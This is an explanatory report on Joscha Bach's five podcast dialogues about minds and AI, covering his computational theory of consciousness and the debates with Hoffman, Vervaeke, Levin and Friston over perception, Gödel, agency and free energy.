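# Joscha Bach in Conversation on Theories of Everything: Five Dialogues on Minds and AI

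## What are these conversations, and what view of the mind does Bach bring to them?

Theories of Everything is a podcast in which Curt Jaimungal, a Torontonian with a degree in mathematical physics, talks to researchers about physics, consciousness, AI and God. By late August 2026 it had 377 episodes. *Curt Jaimungal*, a profile by the Boston public broadcaster GBH, reports 500,000 subscribers and lists Noam Chomsky and Roger Penrose among past guests. Most episodes are long interviews with one person, but in some, two guests talk with each other in a format Jaimungal calls a "theolocution".

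Between January 2022 and December 2023 he did this five times with Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist and AI researcher who had worked at the MIT Media Lab, Harvard and Intel Labs. Bach also created MicroPsi, a computer model of how emotion and motivation shape thinking. The Friston episode is the last known pairing.

| Date | Guest | Guest's field | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 January 2022 | John Vervaeke | Cognitive science | Mind, idealism, consciousness, computation |
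| 7 February 2022 | Donald Hoffman | Psychology of perception | Consciousness, free will, Gödel's incompleteness theorems, whether reality is computational |
| 9 November 2022 | Michael Levin | Developmental biology | Collective intelligence, agency, how bodies take shape |
| 17 October 2023 | Ben Goertzel | AI research | Artificial general intelligence, large language models, conscious machines |
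| 12 December 2023 | Karl Friston | Neuroscience | AI, the self, death, consciousness |

These conversations are long and wander between topics. The first, Theories of Everything's *Joscha Bach Λ John Vervaeke on Mind, Idealism, Consciousness, and Computation* (2022), lasts 193 minutes. The chapter list of Theories of Everything's *Donald Hoffman Λ Joscha Bach on Consciousness, Free Will, Gödel* begins with whether a theory of everything is possible, moves through spacetime, telepathy and a literal reading of the Bible, and reaches the contrast between a physical and a computational world after 42 minutes. Lifeboat Foundation's *The Global Mind, Collective Intelligence, Agency, and Morphogenesis* (2022) includes the show notes for the Levin episode. No full transcripts of the five appear to have been published. This report therefore uses the podcast's notes to establish which topics came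 up, and the speakers' own papers, talks and other interviews to establish what each of them thinks about those topics.

### Three terms

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays. Pain, for example, is usually caused by bodily damage, and it makes an animal pull away, guard the wound and later avoid the place where it was hurt. For a functionalist, any system with a state that plays this role is in pain, whether its substrate, the physical material that runs the process, is neurons or silicon.

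Computationalism goes further and holds that minds are computations. A functionalist could reject this, for instance by arguing that some mental functions need a process no computer can carry out. Bach accepts both views. The *Foundational White Paper* from CIMC, the institute he founded, calls its framework "computationalist functionalist". He counts any system as computational if it can be described by its states and by how one state leads to the next. This broad definition lets him extend the idea from minds to reality as a whole.

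The third term, phenomenal consciousness, is the felt side of experience, such as the redness of a rose or the tang of lemon. The other two terms have to account for it. *The View From Inside* (Lewis, 2026) quotes the philosopher Thomas Nagel's test, that an organism has conscious states only if "there is something that it is like to be that organism".

### A world, and someone in it

Bach gave his fullest recent account of all this to Jim Rutt in *EP 334 Worldviews*, which The Jim Rutt Show (2026) released on 26 February. Rutt is a friendly interviewer and says at the start that he is chairman emeritus of Bach's institute.

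Bach's account begins with perception. He says people experience a model of the physical universe, not the universe itself. The brain builds this model in real time, much as a game engine builds the world of a video game, and uses similar shortcuts. When someone pushes one end of a solid object, tiny waves have to travel through the material before the far end moves, but people experience the whole object moving at once. The model includes only as much detail as the task needs. When Bach drives tired, he sees just two blobs of light instead of a car ahead, and he brakes when they drift apart. He also suggests staring into a mirror for half an hour. The face dissolves into geometry, he says, because it was an interpretation that the brain had laid over the geometry.

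Scientists of perception largely agree on this much, but the next step is more contentious. A scientist examining a person with laboratory instruments would find trillions of cells exchanging signals, and no one in charge of them. Yet the cells act together as if they were one agent with one point of view. Bach's explanation is that the brain models such an agent, the self, and puts it inside the simulated world, where it has a body, wants things and remembers a past. He describes the self to Rutt as "a simulation of what it would be like if I existed". In July 2022, between the Hoffman and Levin episodes, he had said more plainly on an Intel podcast that the self is a story the brain tells itself about a person.

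From this Bach draws his best-known claim, that physical systems cannot be conscious and only a simulation can. In his view, neurons feel nothing, but the character does, because pain, colour and longing are parts of the model, which presents them as happening to the character. Even the sense that things are real is a feature the brain attaches to its contents, like colour or heaviness, and it is present in dreams too. "Simulation" here means the one that runs in a primate's brain, and Bach distinguishes it from the idea that outside programmers are simulating the universe.

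Bach considers the self real to a degree. He takes his definition of "real" from computer science, where to be real is to be implemented, meaning that a pattern exists physically and has causal effects. He gives money as an example. A physicist who tracked pieces of printed paper through space would miss everything important about money, yet money changes what billions of people do, and a stock market could run on computers with no human involvement. The self is real in the same sense because it steers behaviour, but only to a degree, because it also appears to be a single inner someone. Bach compares it to a box whose contents don't match the label.

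### What consciousness is supposed to do

Bach uses "consciousness" more narrowly than "experience" or "selfhood", to mean second-order perception, the perceiving of perceiving. Someone who is conscious of a cup sees it, which is first-order perception, and also perceives, at the same moment and without inferring it, that seeing is happening. This doesn't require a self. Bach says that in some dreams, in deep meditation and in states of flow, there can be awareness of what happens but no "I" to whom it happens. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025), a paper that sets out his view, distinguishes mind, self and consciousness in the same way. The mind is the medium that holds representations, the self is a model of an agent within it, and consciousness is the awareness that perception is occurring.

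Bach says a brain needs this for coherence. On the Intel podcast he compared the mind to an orchestra of about fifty brain areas, each of which listens to its neighbours and improvises on what it hears. The orchestra can play without a conductor, as a free jazz band does, but the conductor makes the playing coherent. By 2026 he preferred a comparison with blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. Many computers each keep a copy of the ledger, and a consensus algorithm keeps the copies in agreement, so that every token is in exactly one wallet at a time. Brain regions have a similar problem, since each one models a part of the world and the models have to fit together.

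Waking up shows what the job involves. Suppose a woman wakes to an alarm in a hotel room. For a second or two she is still dreaming about school, and the ringing seems to be a school bell. But the pressure on her back fits a mattress, the light comes from the wrong side for her bedroom at home, and she is starting to remember yesterday's train. Each of these makes sense on its own, but together they don't form one consistent world. On Bach's account, the mind now perceives its own perceiving. It registers the ringing and also that someone or something is hearing it, which lets it check the pieces against each other. It drops the school, recognizes the ringing as a phone, and corrects its sense of which way the room faces. It attributes what remains to one person, who has a past and a meeting at nine.

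Bach describes his own mornings in a similar way. Scattered activity settles into a single voice, feelings push the voice along, and it starts telling a story about where it has been and where it is going. He compares the onset to a combustion engine that stutters and then runs by itself. He takes this as a reason to think that consciousness is almost binary, with only a narrow fringe between off and on, though he calls this a conjecture. If he is right, people differ in what they are conscious of but hardly at all in whether they are conscious.

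The example also shows where the theory is weak. Something has to reconcile the bell, the mattress and the light, but it is not obvious that it has to perceive its own perceiving. Bach agrees that the reconciling can happen without this. A Waymo driverless taxi combines conflicting sensor data very well, and he thinks it needs no consciousness like ours because training on recorded data has already imposed consistency from outside. Brains have no such training. They organise themselves, and he argues that a conscious observer is the easiest way for a self-organising system to become coherent. He is therefore confident that cats are conscious, because their behaviour would be very difficult to hard-wire. He is agnostic about bacteria, though he expects that they are not conscious. These arguments from simplicity depend on the premise that evolution had no easier way to reach the same result,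 which nobody has yet shown.

### How the view has moved since 2020

Bach had been on the podcast alone in October 2020, in an episode now titled *Joscha Bach Why Consciousness Is Computation All the Way Down*. Its description presents his theory as a model of "control, attention, and reflective recall". Memory is central to that version, in which a mind directs its attention and can later recall having done so. In 2026 he emphasizes the present moment. He tells Rutt that second-order perception is immediate and involves no inference, and the notes to a talk from the same year, Lifeboat Foundation's *Joscha Bach delivers “The Machine Consciousness Hypothesis” at Future Day 2026*, refer to perception of perception and the maintenance of coherence. The idea of a conductor links the two versions, and its name has stuck. In his solo survey, *The Deepest Theories of Consciousness*, Jaimungal calls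 the whole account "Joscha Bach's Conductor Theory".

It is hard to say how much of this is a change of mind and how much a change of vocabulary, but some of the differences matter. A conductor is one part of the orchestra's arrangement that attends to all the others, whereas a consensus algorithm is a procedure that every part follows without a leader. Bach has also changed how he relates consciousness to learning. In 2022 he said that one can be conscious without being able to learn, so long as working memory keeps updating. In 2026 he proposed, "for the sake of the argument", that consciousness is a particular kind of learning algorithm. *Joscha Bach on Synthetic Intelligence annotated*, a commentary on an earlier interview with Rutt, points out a similar inconsistency, in that Bach gives consciousness two different functions in one conversation. In one of those passages he connects it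 with the slowness of nerve signals, which take hundreds of milliseconds to cross the neocortex, and grants that a machine might get the same result by brute force.

### Why should any of it be felt?

If the theory is right in every detail, it explains how the woman in the hotel came to know where she was, but it does not obviously explain why waking up felt like anything. One can imagine the same regions reaching the same consensus, with a model of an observer in the middle of it, without any experience. Philosophers call this the hard problem of consciousness, and it is the main objection to every functionalist theory, including Bach's.

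Bach replies that the objection looks for feeling in the wrong place. Examining neurons will not reveal pain, just as studying a banknote's ink will not reveal its value. He holds that pain exists at the level of the model, and feels real to the character because the character is part of the model too.

The comparison with money assumes the point in dispute. Once someone knows what people, banks and computers do with money, there is nothing more to learn about why it is money. A functionalist expects the same to be true of experience. The objector holds that even after every function has been explained, a fact about experience would remain unexplained.

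Bach has a stronger case against panpsychism, the view that some form of experience is present throughout nature, even in simple things. Many panpsychists reason that if no arrangement of matter could produce feeling, then feeling must belong to matter itself. He answers that mass and energy have exact formulas, while nobody can say what the consciousness of a particle would be. Consciousness also changes when something disturbs the brain, and it seems to run at the pace of neurons, around twenty cycles a second, which is far slower than particles interact. These are good reasons to look for consciousness in brains, but they do not show that computation is what matters there, because an anaesthetic disrupts living tissue and the computation in it at the same time. Seth (2026), in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, accepts the link with the brain but concludes that consciousness is more likely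 a property of life than of computation. The dispute remains unresolved. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, a blog post of 1 December, doubts both the claim that AI is obviously not conscious and the claim that it probably already is.

Bach does not treat the matter as closed. In January 2025, he told the physicist Steve Hsu on Manifold that he did not yet have "a good handle on the phenomenological side", because real and made-up experience are both virtual. The difficulty follows from his theory. If the one who feels is a character in a model, something has to distinguish that character from one in a novel who is also described as being in pain. The natural candidate is the test he applies to money, which is whether the pattern is implemented and has causal effects of its own.

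## Is reality a computation, and can a mind do more than compute?

Bach judges whether something is real by asking what implements it. Physical things such as computers and neurons implement money and the self. The test is harder to apply to physical things. Donald Hoffman, a professor of cognitive sciences at the University of California, Irvine, thinks they aren't fundamental either, and that brains and tables are images in a perceiver's mind. Bach thinks computation underlies physical things.

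### Seeing what pays

Hoffman's interface theory of perception holds that evolution did not favour accurate senses. Many scientists of perception assume that it did, because animals that saw the world as it was would have left more offspring. Hoffman compares perception to a computer desktop, where a blue rectangular icon lets someone open a file without knowing anything about circuits, although nothing inside the machine is blue or rectangular. He argues that spacetime is the desktop and objects are the icons. *Objects of consciousness*, a paper on the theory, argues that something in the world triggers our perception of a lion but almost surely doesn't resemble a lion.

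The argument turns on payoffs. Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020), in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, a paper that Hoffman co-wrote, give the example of oxygen, which kills people when there is too little or too much of it. Suppose, similarly, that a resource x runs from 0 to 100 and pays an animal

10 − |x − 50|/5.

The best amount is 50, which pays 10, and the payoff falls to 0 at both ends of the range. The animal has to choose between a patch with 45, worth 9, and a patch with 95, worth 1. Its senses give it only one of two signals about each patch. If the signals are "below 50" and "above 50", the animal can tell which patch holds more, but the average payoff in each half of the range is 5, so it can only guess, with an expected payoff of 5. If the signals are "25 to 75" and "outside", the average payoffs are 7.5 and 2.5, so the animal picks the patch with 45 and gets 9.

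Very small and very large amounts look the same to the more successful animal, so its senses don't preserve the order of amounts, but selection would still favour it. A different payoff would reverse the result. If an amount x were worth x/10, so that more was always better, an animal that saw "below" and "above" would pick 95 and get 9.5, while one that saw "25 to 75" and "outside" would have to guess and would get 7 on average.

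Prakash and colleagues therefore ask how often payoffs follow the order of things in the world. There are mⁿ − (m − 1)ⁿ ways to assign m payoff values to n states of the world so that at least one state earns the top value. With ten states and ten values, that is about 6.5 billion, of which fewer than 100,000 preserve the order. The share goes to zero as the number of states grows. They prove similar results for three other structures, two of which concern symmetry and rotation, and conclude that evolution almost surely gave us senses that misrepresent all of these structures.

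The count treats every assignment as equally likely, which Prakash and colleagues defend as the unbiased choice. But payoffs in nature rarely vary so abruptly. Eleven berries are worth about as much as ten, so payoffs often preserve nearness even where they don't preserve order, and the paper lists nearness among the structures that still need study. Needs also change. An animal may want 50 today and as much as it can store tomorrow, and senses that track the amount itself serve both purposes. Even the signal "25 to 75" is a crude but correct report about the patch. The argument gives good reason to think that senses select and recode what is there, but much less reason to think that nothing out there resembles a lion.

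A more familiar objection is that the argument undermines its own evidence. Biologists learned about natural selection from fossils, finches and DNA, all of which they perceived in space and time. If these are only icons, it is unclear why anyone should trust the theory built on them. Prakash and colleagues reply that evolution has an algorithmic core of variation, selection and retention, often called Universal Darwinism, which makes no assumptions about DNA or organisms. This keeps the argument from contradicting itself. But an algorithm is a piece of mathematics, and mathematics alone cannot establish that this one shaped human eyes. The evidence for that still comes from things biologists perceived, such as fossils and finches.

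### Conscious agents

Hoffman also has a view about what lies behind the interface. *Fusions of Consciousness*, a later paper on his theory, holds that quantum theory and gravity together show that spacetime is "doomed" as a basic ingredient of the world. Hoffman replaces it with what UC Irvine's *Consciousness and the illusion of reality* (2023) describes as a realm of "conscious agents", from which the physical world emerges. In his mathematics, an agent has experiences and chooses actions, probabilities link the two, and each agent's actions affect what others experience. This is a form of idealism, the view that mind or experience is fundamental and matter depends on it. *What if consciousness is not an emergent property of the brain?*, a survey of challenges to materialism, reports that he also claims the equations of quantum mechanics follow from interactions between agents.

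The evolutionary argument that the senses hide the structure of the world does not show that the hidden world consists of experiences. It could equally consist of fields or bits. *Interfacing consciousness*, which tries to join the two theories, acknowledges that the theory of conscious agents on its own seems somewhat removed from everyday brain research.

### Bach's alternative

Bach set out his view of reality at length in the Future of Life Institute's *Joscha Bach and Anthony Aguirre on Digital Physics* (2021), a conversation with the physicist Anthony Aguirre. He said the most basic description of the universe is a set of states that changes step by step. Particles and fields are other ways to describe those changes, and each requires extra assumptions. When Aguirre asked how he knew this, Bach answered "I don't" and called it the easiest explanation.

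If to exist is to be implemented, something has to implement the universe. Bach suggested that existence may be the default, so that everything that can be implemented exists. The universe would then be a superposition of all finite automata, machines that go from one state to the next by a fixed rule. He called this a very vague intuition. He also said that it makes no sense to talk of a universe that isn't implemented, because no consistent language could describe it. That answer stretches his test for existence a long way, since there is nothing underneath the universe to implement it.

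The claim about language comes from constructive mathematics, in which a mathematical object exists only if there is a way to construct it. Classical mathematicians also accept proofs that an object exists without constructing it. For example, they can prove that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational by considering √2 to the power of √2. If this number is rational, it is an example. If it is irrational, raising it to the power of √2 gives 2, which is rational. One of the two cases must hold, but the proof does not establish which, so a constructivist does not accept it as it stands.

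Bach uses the example of pi, which he describes as a function, a procedure that yields as many digits as anyone has the time and energy to compute. In his view, no physical process can depend on having all of them. He also wants to tie truth to what people can prove or compute. According to the notes from Theories of Everything, almost fifteen minutes of the Hoffman episode were about this proposal, under a heading that connects it with Gödel.

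### What Gödel proved

Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a computer could check. In its modern form, the theorem is that any consistent formal system strong enough for basic arithmetic has a sentence in its language that it can neither prove nor disprove. Gödel constructed a sentence G that amounts to "G has no proof in this system". If the system is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true.

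Anyone who equates truth with provability in one system has to deny that last step. Constructivists usually avoid the problem by allowing proofs by any acceptable method, in any system. But Bach draws a much larger conclusion from Gödel. He told Aguirre that any formal language that assumes infinitely accurate computation runs into contradictions, and said, "This is the conclusion of Gödel."

The theorem shows a gap in consistent systems, not a contradiction, and constructive arithmetic has the same gap. The incompleteness comes from the whole numbers, the part of mathematics that Bach trusts most, rather than from continuous quantities. Alfred Tarski proved that the elementary algebra of the real numbers is complete, so its axioms settle every question that can be stated in it.

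### Can a mathematician outdo every machine?

Two hours into the episode, the conversation turned to an argument that uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem against computationalism. The philosopher John Lucas published it in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed it. Suppose that a formal system F captures all the arithmetic that a mathematician, Ada, can establish. If F is consistent, it cannot prove its Gödel sentence G. But Ada has followed Gödel's reasoning and sees that G is true. She can therefore establish something that F cannot, so F did not capture all her abilities. The same reasoning applies to every formal system, and Lucas and Penrose conclude that no machine can match her.

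The argument is weakest in assuming that Ada can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional as well. To conclude that G is true, Ada has to know that F is consistent, and F is supposed to be a full account of her own mathematical reasoning. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), which classifies objections to digital consciousness, presents the argument as resting on people's ability to intuit that many formal systems are consistent. This is plausible for small, familiar systems, but F would be enormous, and Ada might not recognise it as a description of herself. Such intuitions have also failed before, as when Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the foundation for arithmetic that Gottlob Frege had spent years building.

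*Incompleteness theorems via Turing category* (2024), a paper that takes Penrose's idea seriously, makes the assumption explicit. Its idealised mathematician knows the definition of their own system and asserts that it is sound. Without some such assumption, Gödel's results support only the conclusion that either the mind surpasses every machine or there are arithmetic problems the mind can never solve.

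*Provability of Consistency*, published in November 2026, challenges the argument by examining what the machine can prove. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, cannot prove the formula that logicians normally use to express its consistency. But the paper shows that Peano arithmetic can verify its own consistency in the sense that the mathematician David Hilbert had in mind, which concerns actual derivations. This removes Ada's supposed advantage in knowing about consistency, although F still cannot prove G.

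Bach's own, simpler reply to Penrose is that people can't carry out infinitely many steps any more than computers can. When mathematicians wrote as if they could, he says, they were using an elegant notation for something they never did. This is a good answer, and it doesn't depend on his reading of Gödel.

### Must nature be algorithmic?

Bach needs more than this to show that the universe computes. Aguirre pointed out that physics, including quantum mechanics, uses real numbers and smooth change throughout, and that there is no obvious way to rewrite it in digital form. He said it would be surprising for this mathematics to work so well if it were fundamentally the wrong kind. Bach replied that very large numbers of discrete parts look continuous, like the geometry in a computer game, and predicted that the final theory of physics will need only integers. He also said that in an informal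 survey at a physics conference, about 6% of some 200 respondents were open to digital physics.

The Hoffman episode had a chapter on whether real numbers exist, followed by one on the Berkeley computer scientist Edward Lee's point that reality is not necessarily algorithmic. Lee argues this in his book *Plato and the Nerd*. Every algorithm is a finite text, so all possible algorithms could in principle be put in a numbered list. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no such list can include all the real numbers. If nature has continuous quantities, algorithms cannot do most of what nature could do, and Lee sees no reason why nature should be limited to what they can do.

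Measurement will not easily settle whether reality is continuous, because every instrument has finite precision. Bach agrees that observations have finite resolution, and told Aguirre that his view changes nothing in practice for the working physicist. His case against continuity therefore depends on the supposed contradiction, which neither Gödel nor anyone else has found. That leaves only the appeal to simplicity, which makes a computational universe a reasonable conjecture.

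Bach may have moved towards a more modest view. In 2021 he said that the universe "is made from integers", but in 2026 he told Rutt that computation is "an epistemological position", a claim about the languages minds and sciences use to describe things. Lee could accept much of the later statement, since a digital description of a thing can be useful even if the thing is continuous.

### Free will

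In the episode, Hoffman and Bach each have a chapter on free will. Bach's account of agents suggests that people can make choices even if the universe follows a fixed rule. He told Rutt that a hungry person acts because of a model of the future in which they have eaten, so the goal explains the behaviour better than any single earlier event does. He told Aguirre that people are not in charge of their own motivation but can direct their attention, and that what they learn by doing so changes how they act. A man who notices that he is reaching for a third drink and thinks of tomorrow morning has more control than one who just drinks it, even if both obey the same physical rule. Philosophers call this kind of position compatibilism because it holds that freedom is compatible with determinism.

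Choice is more basic in Hoffman's theory, because his world is made of agents that select actions. He therefore doesn't have to explain how choice arises from matter. But his mathematics describes the choices by their probabilities, and a probability alone doesn't distinguish a free decision from a coin toss.

### Knowing what matters

John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist at the University of Toronto, uses the term "relevance realization" for the ability to focus on what matters without first ruling out everything else. People use this ability all day without noticing. For example, a woman who smells smoke in her kitchen looks at the pan. If she had to check every fact in the room for its bearing on the smoke, including the number of tiles on the wall and the colour of the kettle, she would never get to the pan.

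Two years after his 2022 conversation with Bach, John Vervaeke co-wrote a paper arguing that the ability to pick out what is relevant is not computational. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) says that an algorithm works in a "small world", where someone has already fixed the possible states, moves and goals, while organisms live in a "large world", where nobody has fixed them. To use an algorithm, or even a rule of thumb, an organism must first turn its situation into a well-defined problem, and that already requires knowing what is relevant.

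Using another algorithm for this earlier step leads to an infinite regress, because each algorithm needs a well-defined problem to start from. A programmer also can't write a general test for relevance, because the things that matter in different situations have no property in common. The paper says that Vervaeke's earlier account, in which a mind divides its resources among competing goals, was still computational, so he may have been closer to Bach in 2022 than the paper suggests.

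Programs can do some of this work. *Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026) turns Vervaeke's theory into design principles for an AI system that answers questions about large document collections. A language model summarises what each document contributes to the question, then does so again after reading its summaries of all the others, so a detail that first looked unimportant can become important. One test question asked how many people Dracula killed in Bram Stoker's novel. A newspaper in the story reports an unidentified corpse tied to a ship's helm, which means little until one reads in the ship's log that the captain planned to tie himself there. The system found all 13 victims, which none of the nine rival systems did. On two benchmarks it beat the best rival by about 20 and 8 percentage points.

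The system escapes the regress by starting with a rough guess and revising it. Organisms seem to do something similar. Jaeger and colleagues themselves say that bacteria can tell good from bad because of trial and error over countless generations. If inherited guesses can stop the regress for a bacterium, it is not clear why training couldn't stop it for a machine. But someone else gave the Dracula system its question, and the system had no stake in the answer, so its success doesn't affect the paper's argument about goals.

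Jaeger and colleagues also compare their conclusion to Gödel's, asking why the world should be completely formalisable if mathematics is not. They allow that a program can imitate parts of relevance realization, but hold that it will never capture the whole, because evolution keeps creating possibilities that nobody could have listed in advance. But a process can be open-ended and impossible to predict in full and still be a computation. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off by a few fixed rules, so the game is a computation. Yet no algorithm can answer every question about what its patterns will eventually do, and nobody could have predicted from the rules all the gliders and working computers that people have since found in it.

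A weakness in Bach's own position is that his definition of computation is broad enough to cover a waterfall as well as a bacterium. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* warns that if everything implements everything, the claim that minds are computations explains nothing. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of computationalism from November, adds that it is hard to see how an abstract formal structure could cause anything. Bach can answer that an implemented pattern does have effects, but he still has to say which patterns make a mind.

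### Where Bach and his guests part

Bach and Hoffman agree that the world people perceive is a construction and that spacetime is not fundamental. Bach told Aguirre that space describes what happens at certain scales but fails as a description at others. They disagree about what underlies the perceived world. Hoffman starts with experience and has to recover physics from it, including the specific values that laboratories measure, whereas Bach starts with states that feel nothing and has to explain how a feeling observer arises among them. Neither has fully succeeded, though Bach can at least draw on the effects of anaesthetics and brain injuries on experience, which Hoffman has to reinterpret as events within the perceptual interface.

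Bach and Vervaeke agree that things stand out only for someone. Bach says minds divide the universe into objects according to what is salient and what compresses well. Jaeger and colleagues compare a paramecium and a porpoise, which both live in water. The tiny paramecium has to drill through the water as if it were syrup, while the porpoise hardly notices the thickness and needs a streamlined body. Bach could describe these as two models of the same physical patterns. Jaeger and colleagues hold that a model matters to an animal only because the animal can die. Bach's MicroPsi gives a program motives, but on their view motives that a programmer installs merely imitate an organism's own.

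## What makes something an agent or a self, and does it need a living body?

If Jaeger and colleagues are right to tie meaning to mortality, a program that risks nothing is just a tool, however clever it is. Two of Bach's conversation partners approach the same problem through biology. Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, studies how cells cooperate to build and repair bodies, and finds goals in systems much simpler than brains. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, starts by mathematically describing anything that persists.

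Tufts University lists the Levin episode at 1 hour 56 minutes. According to Lifeboat Foundation's notes, almost thirteen minutes of it are about "competence", the largest insight of both Bach and Levin. Later chapters cover Bach's doubts about goals, then the goals of flatworms.

### The size of a goal

Levin compares agents by their cognitive light cone, the extent in space and time of the largest goal a system can pursue. A bacterium pursues sugar over a tiny distance and a few minutes. A dog may guard a garden for years but cannot work towards anything in the next town. A person can campaign for a treaty that will matter mostly after their death. Seeing a distant galaxy does not extend an astronomer's light cone to it, because the cone is defined by goals rather than perception.

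Levin also uses the idea to explain how cells form bodies. Cells that share electrical signals can pursue a goal the size of an organ, such as a complete limb. In his account of cancer, a cell that drops out of this network goes back to pursuing cell-sized goals. But the size of a system's goals doesn't measure how well it solves problems. A thermostat that holds a warehouse at 5 °C for fifty years covers more space and time than a mouse looking for a crumb, but the mouse is much better at solving problems.

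Before measuring a system's goal, we need a reason to think it has one, and Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, treats this as a question for experiment. He places every system on an "axis of persuadability" according to which tools give the most prediction and control for the least effort and knowledge. Correcting a clock that runs fast requires adjusting its works, while a thermostat needs only a new setting, which a person can choose without knowing how the boiler works. A dog learns from rewards, and a human being may change course because of one good argument. Neither a system's material nor its origin determines its place on the axis.

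This seems to make agency depend on the observer. Someone who has never seen inside a thermostat may find it useful to think that it wants the room warmer, while an engineer with the circuit diagram gains little by thinking this way. Levin accepts that estimates of intelligence reveal as much about the observer as about the system. But this dependence has limits, since even someone with a complete map of a dog's neurons would have no quicker way to make it sit than offering a biscuit. It is a fact about some systems that describing them in terms of goals is most efficient for every observer we know of.

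### Two heads from normal genes

Levin's best-known evidence comes from planarians, flatworms that regrow whole bodies from fragments. His team used the species *Dugesia japonica*. According to The Scientist's *Flatworms Synapses Steer Body Shape*, they gave the worms a drug that temporarily blocked the channels through which neighbouring cells exchange electrical signals. The Allen Institute reports that when the team cut up the treated worms, 25% regenerated with two heads and 72% with one.

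The researchers at first thought the one-headed worms were unaffected. But when they cut these worms again, they got the same ratio of two-headed to one-headed animals. The worms' tissues, stem cells and activity of key genes that distinguish head from tail had all matched those of untreated worms. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* also reports that *Dugesia* worms that have grown two heads keep regenerating two heads in plain water, long after the drug has left their tissues.

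Something other than the genes and the visible anatomy must therefore carry information about the body to be built. Levin says an electrical pattern across the worm's body carries it, and he compares the treatment to changing the software on unmodified hardware. The experimenters could change the number of heads without knowing how cells make a head, just as someone can set a thermostat without understanding the boiler. This is good evidence for a stored target but weaker evidence that the target is precise, since most of the worms ended up with an unstable mixture of two outcomes, and Levin says his laboratory does not yet have complete control.

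### Controllers and software

Bach thinks an agent needs more than a target. He told Rutt that an agent is a controller that models the future and uses the model to decide what to do. He had earlier explained where such controllers come from in a separate discussion with Levin and Chris Fields, a researcher in quantum information and biology. The Levin Lab's *Conversations and Guests* dates that discussion to 3 June 2024, nineteen months after the podcast episode.

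In Thoughtforms Life's transcript, *Conversation between Joscha Bach, Chris Fields, and Michael Levin*, Bach starts with a hand moving through bathwater. Most of the waves die away, but a vortex lasts for a while because it keeps moving its contents around the same small volume. It needs no intelligence, since it is just what remains when other patterns have gone. A molecule does a little more, because it springs back when squeezed. Bach says a cell is an agent because it controls future states. It models the paths ahead and can stay stable in far more complicated circumstances.

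Levin asked whether this picture has room for errors. Chemistry never makes mistakes, he said, but a developing embryo does, and we call the results birth defects. Bach answered that the important pattern in living things is software, which stays the same while the parts that run it change. A mind can recruit other neurons when some fail. He said this was why he had become an animist in recent years, though he had not concluded that physicalism, the view that everything is physical, is wrong. He thinks such patterns exist because they compress the world enough to make it controllable.

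The two views are close in practice. When Levin asked how anyone could tell whether a storm on Jupiter had a mind, Bach proposed simulating it from physics and looking for behaviour that makes sense only if the storm has memory and models the future. Levin would also attribute agency to a system when that helps explain its behaviour. But for Bach the model has to exist inside the system, and the flatworm shows the difference. Its electrical pattern specifies a body that does not exist yet, much as a thermostat's setting specifies a temperature the room has not reached. The experiment does not show whether the worm's cells compare possible futures or just correct deviations as they arise.

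Levin has since extended his claims to machines. His laboratory studied simple sorting algorithms, such as bubble sort, which swaps neighbouring numbers that are in the wrong order. In its version, each number follows the rule for itself, and some numbers are stuck. The list sometimes becomes less sorted before it becomes more sorted, although the algorithm contains no instruction to accept a temporary loss for a later gain. In 2025 Levin discussed such results with the neuroscientist Anil Seth, and Jaimungal advertised the episode with the idea that consciousness might exist in the "spaces between the algorithm". The same year, Levin said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that we use the word "physics" for systems that seem to suit a very simple, low-agency model. In an interview with Thought Economics, he said that cognition came before life.

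The sorting result does not support so strong a claim. A person following the same rules on the same list with a pencil would get the same temporary setback, so the algorithm determines everything that happens. No line of it describes the setback, just as no rule in the Game of Life describes gliders. Fields raised another difficulty in 2024. He said that ideally one would see a system change its own environment for its own future benefit, but in the sorting experiments "the environment is us".

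### Surprise and free energy

Fields also told Bach that his story of self-stabilising patterns translates easily into Friston's terms. Friston's free energy principle is the claim that systems that persist behave as if minimising a bound on the surprise of their sensory states. Surprise has a technical meaning here. If an observation o has probability p(o), its surprise is −ln p(o), so unlikely observations have high surprise. Calculating it directly means adding up every possible cause of the observation, which is usually impractical. Free energy is a quantity that never falls below the surprise and is easier to work with:

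F = KL[q(s)‖p(s)] − E_q[ln p(o|s)].

Here, s is the hidden state of the world behind the observation. The prior, p(s), is the probability of each hidden state before the observation, and q(s) is the system's current belief about the hidden state. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln[q(s)/p(s)] weighted by q. It measures how far the belief has moved from the prior and is zero when the two are the same. The likelihood, p(o|s), is the probability of the observation given a particular hidden state, and E_q is an average weighted by the belief. The second term is large when the system assigns high probability to states that would rarely produce the observation.

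Suppose a mouse hears a rustle, which could come from a cat or the wind. Both are equally likely beforehand. A cat would produce this sound with probability 0.9 and the wind with probability 0.1.

| Belief (cat/wind) | Departure from prior | Poor fit to the sound | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 90/10 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| 100/0 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.80 |

If the mouse keeps its belief at 50/50, there is no penalty for departing from the prior, but the belief fits the sound badly, and F ≈ 1.20. Moving to 90/10 adds a penalty of 0.37 but improves the fit by more than that, which lowers F to about 0.69. Certainty that it was a cat fits the sound even better but departs too far from the prior. The best belief is 90/10, which is also the one that Bayes' rule gives. The overall probability of the rustle was 0.5, so its surprise is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69, which equals the free energy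 at 90/10.

Further thinking won't lower it, but the mouse can act. If it runs to its burrow, it will soon sense darkness, warmth and the smell of its nest, all of which are ordinary for a mouse. In Friston's theory, perception and action serve the same end, since an animal can either adjust its beliefs to fit the world or change the world to fit what it expects of its life.
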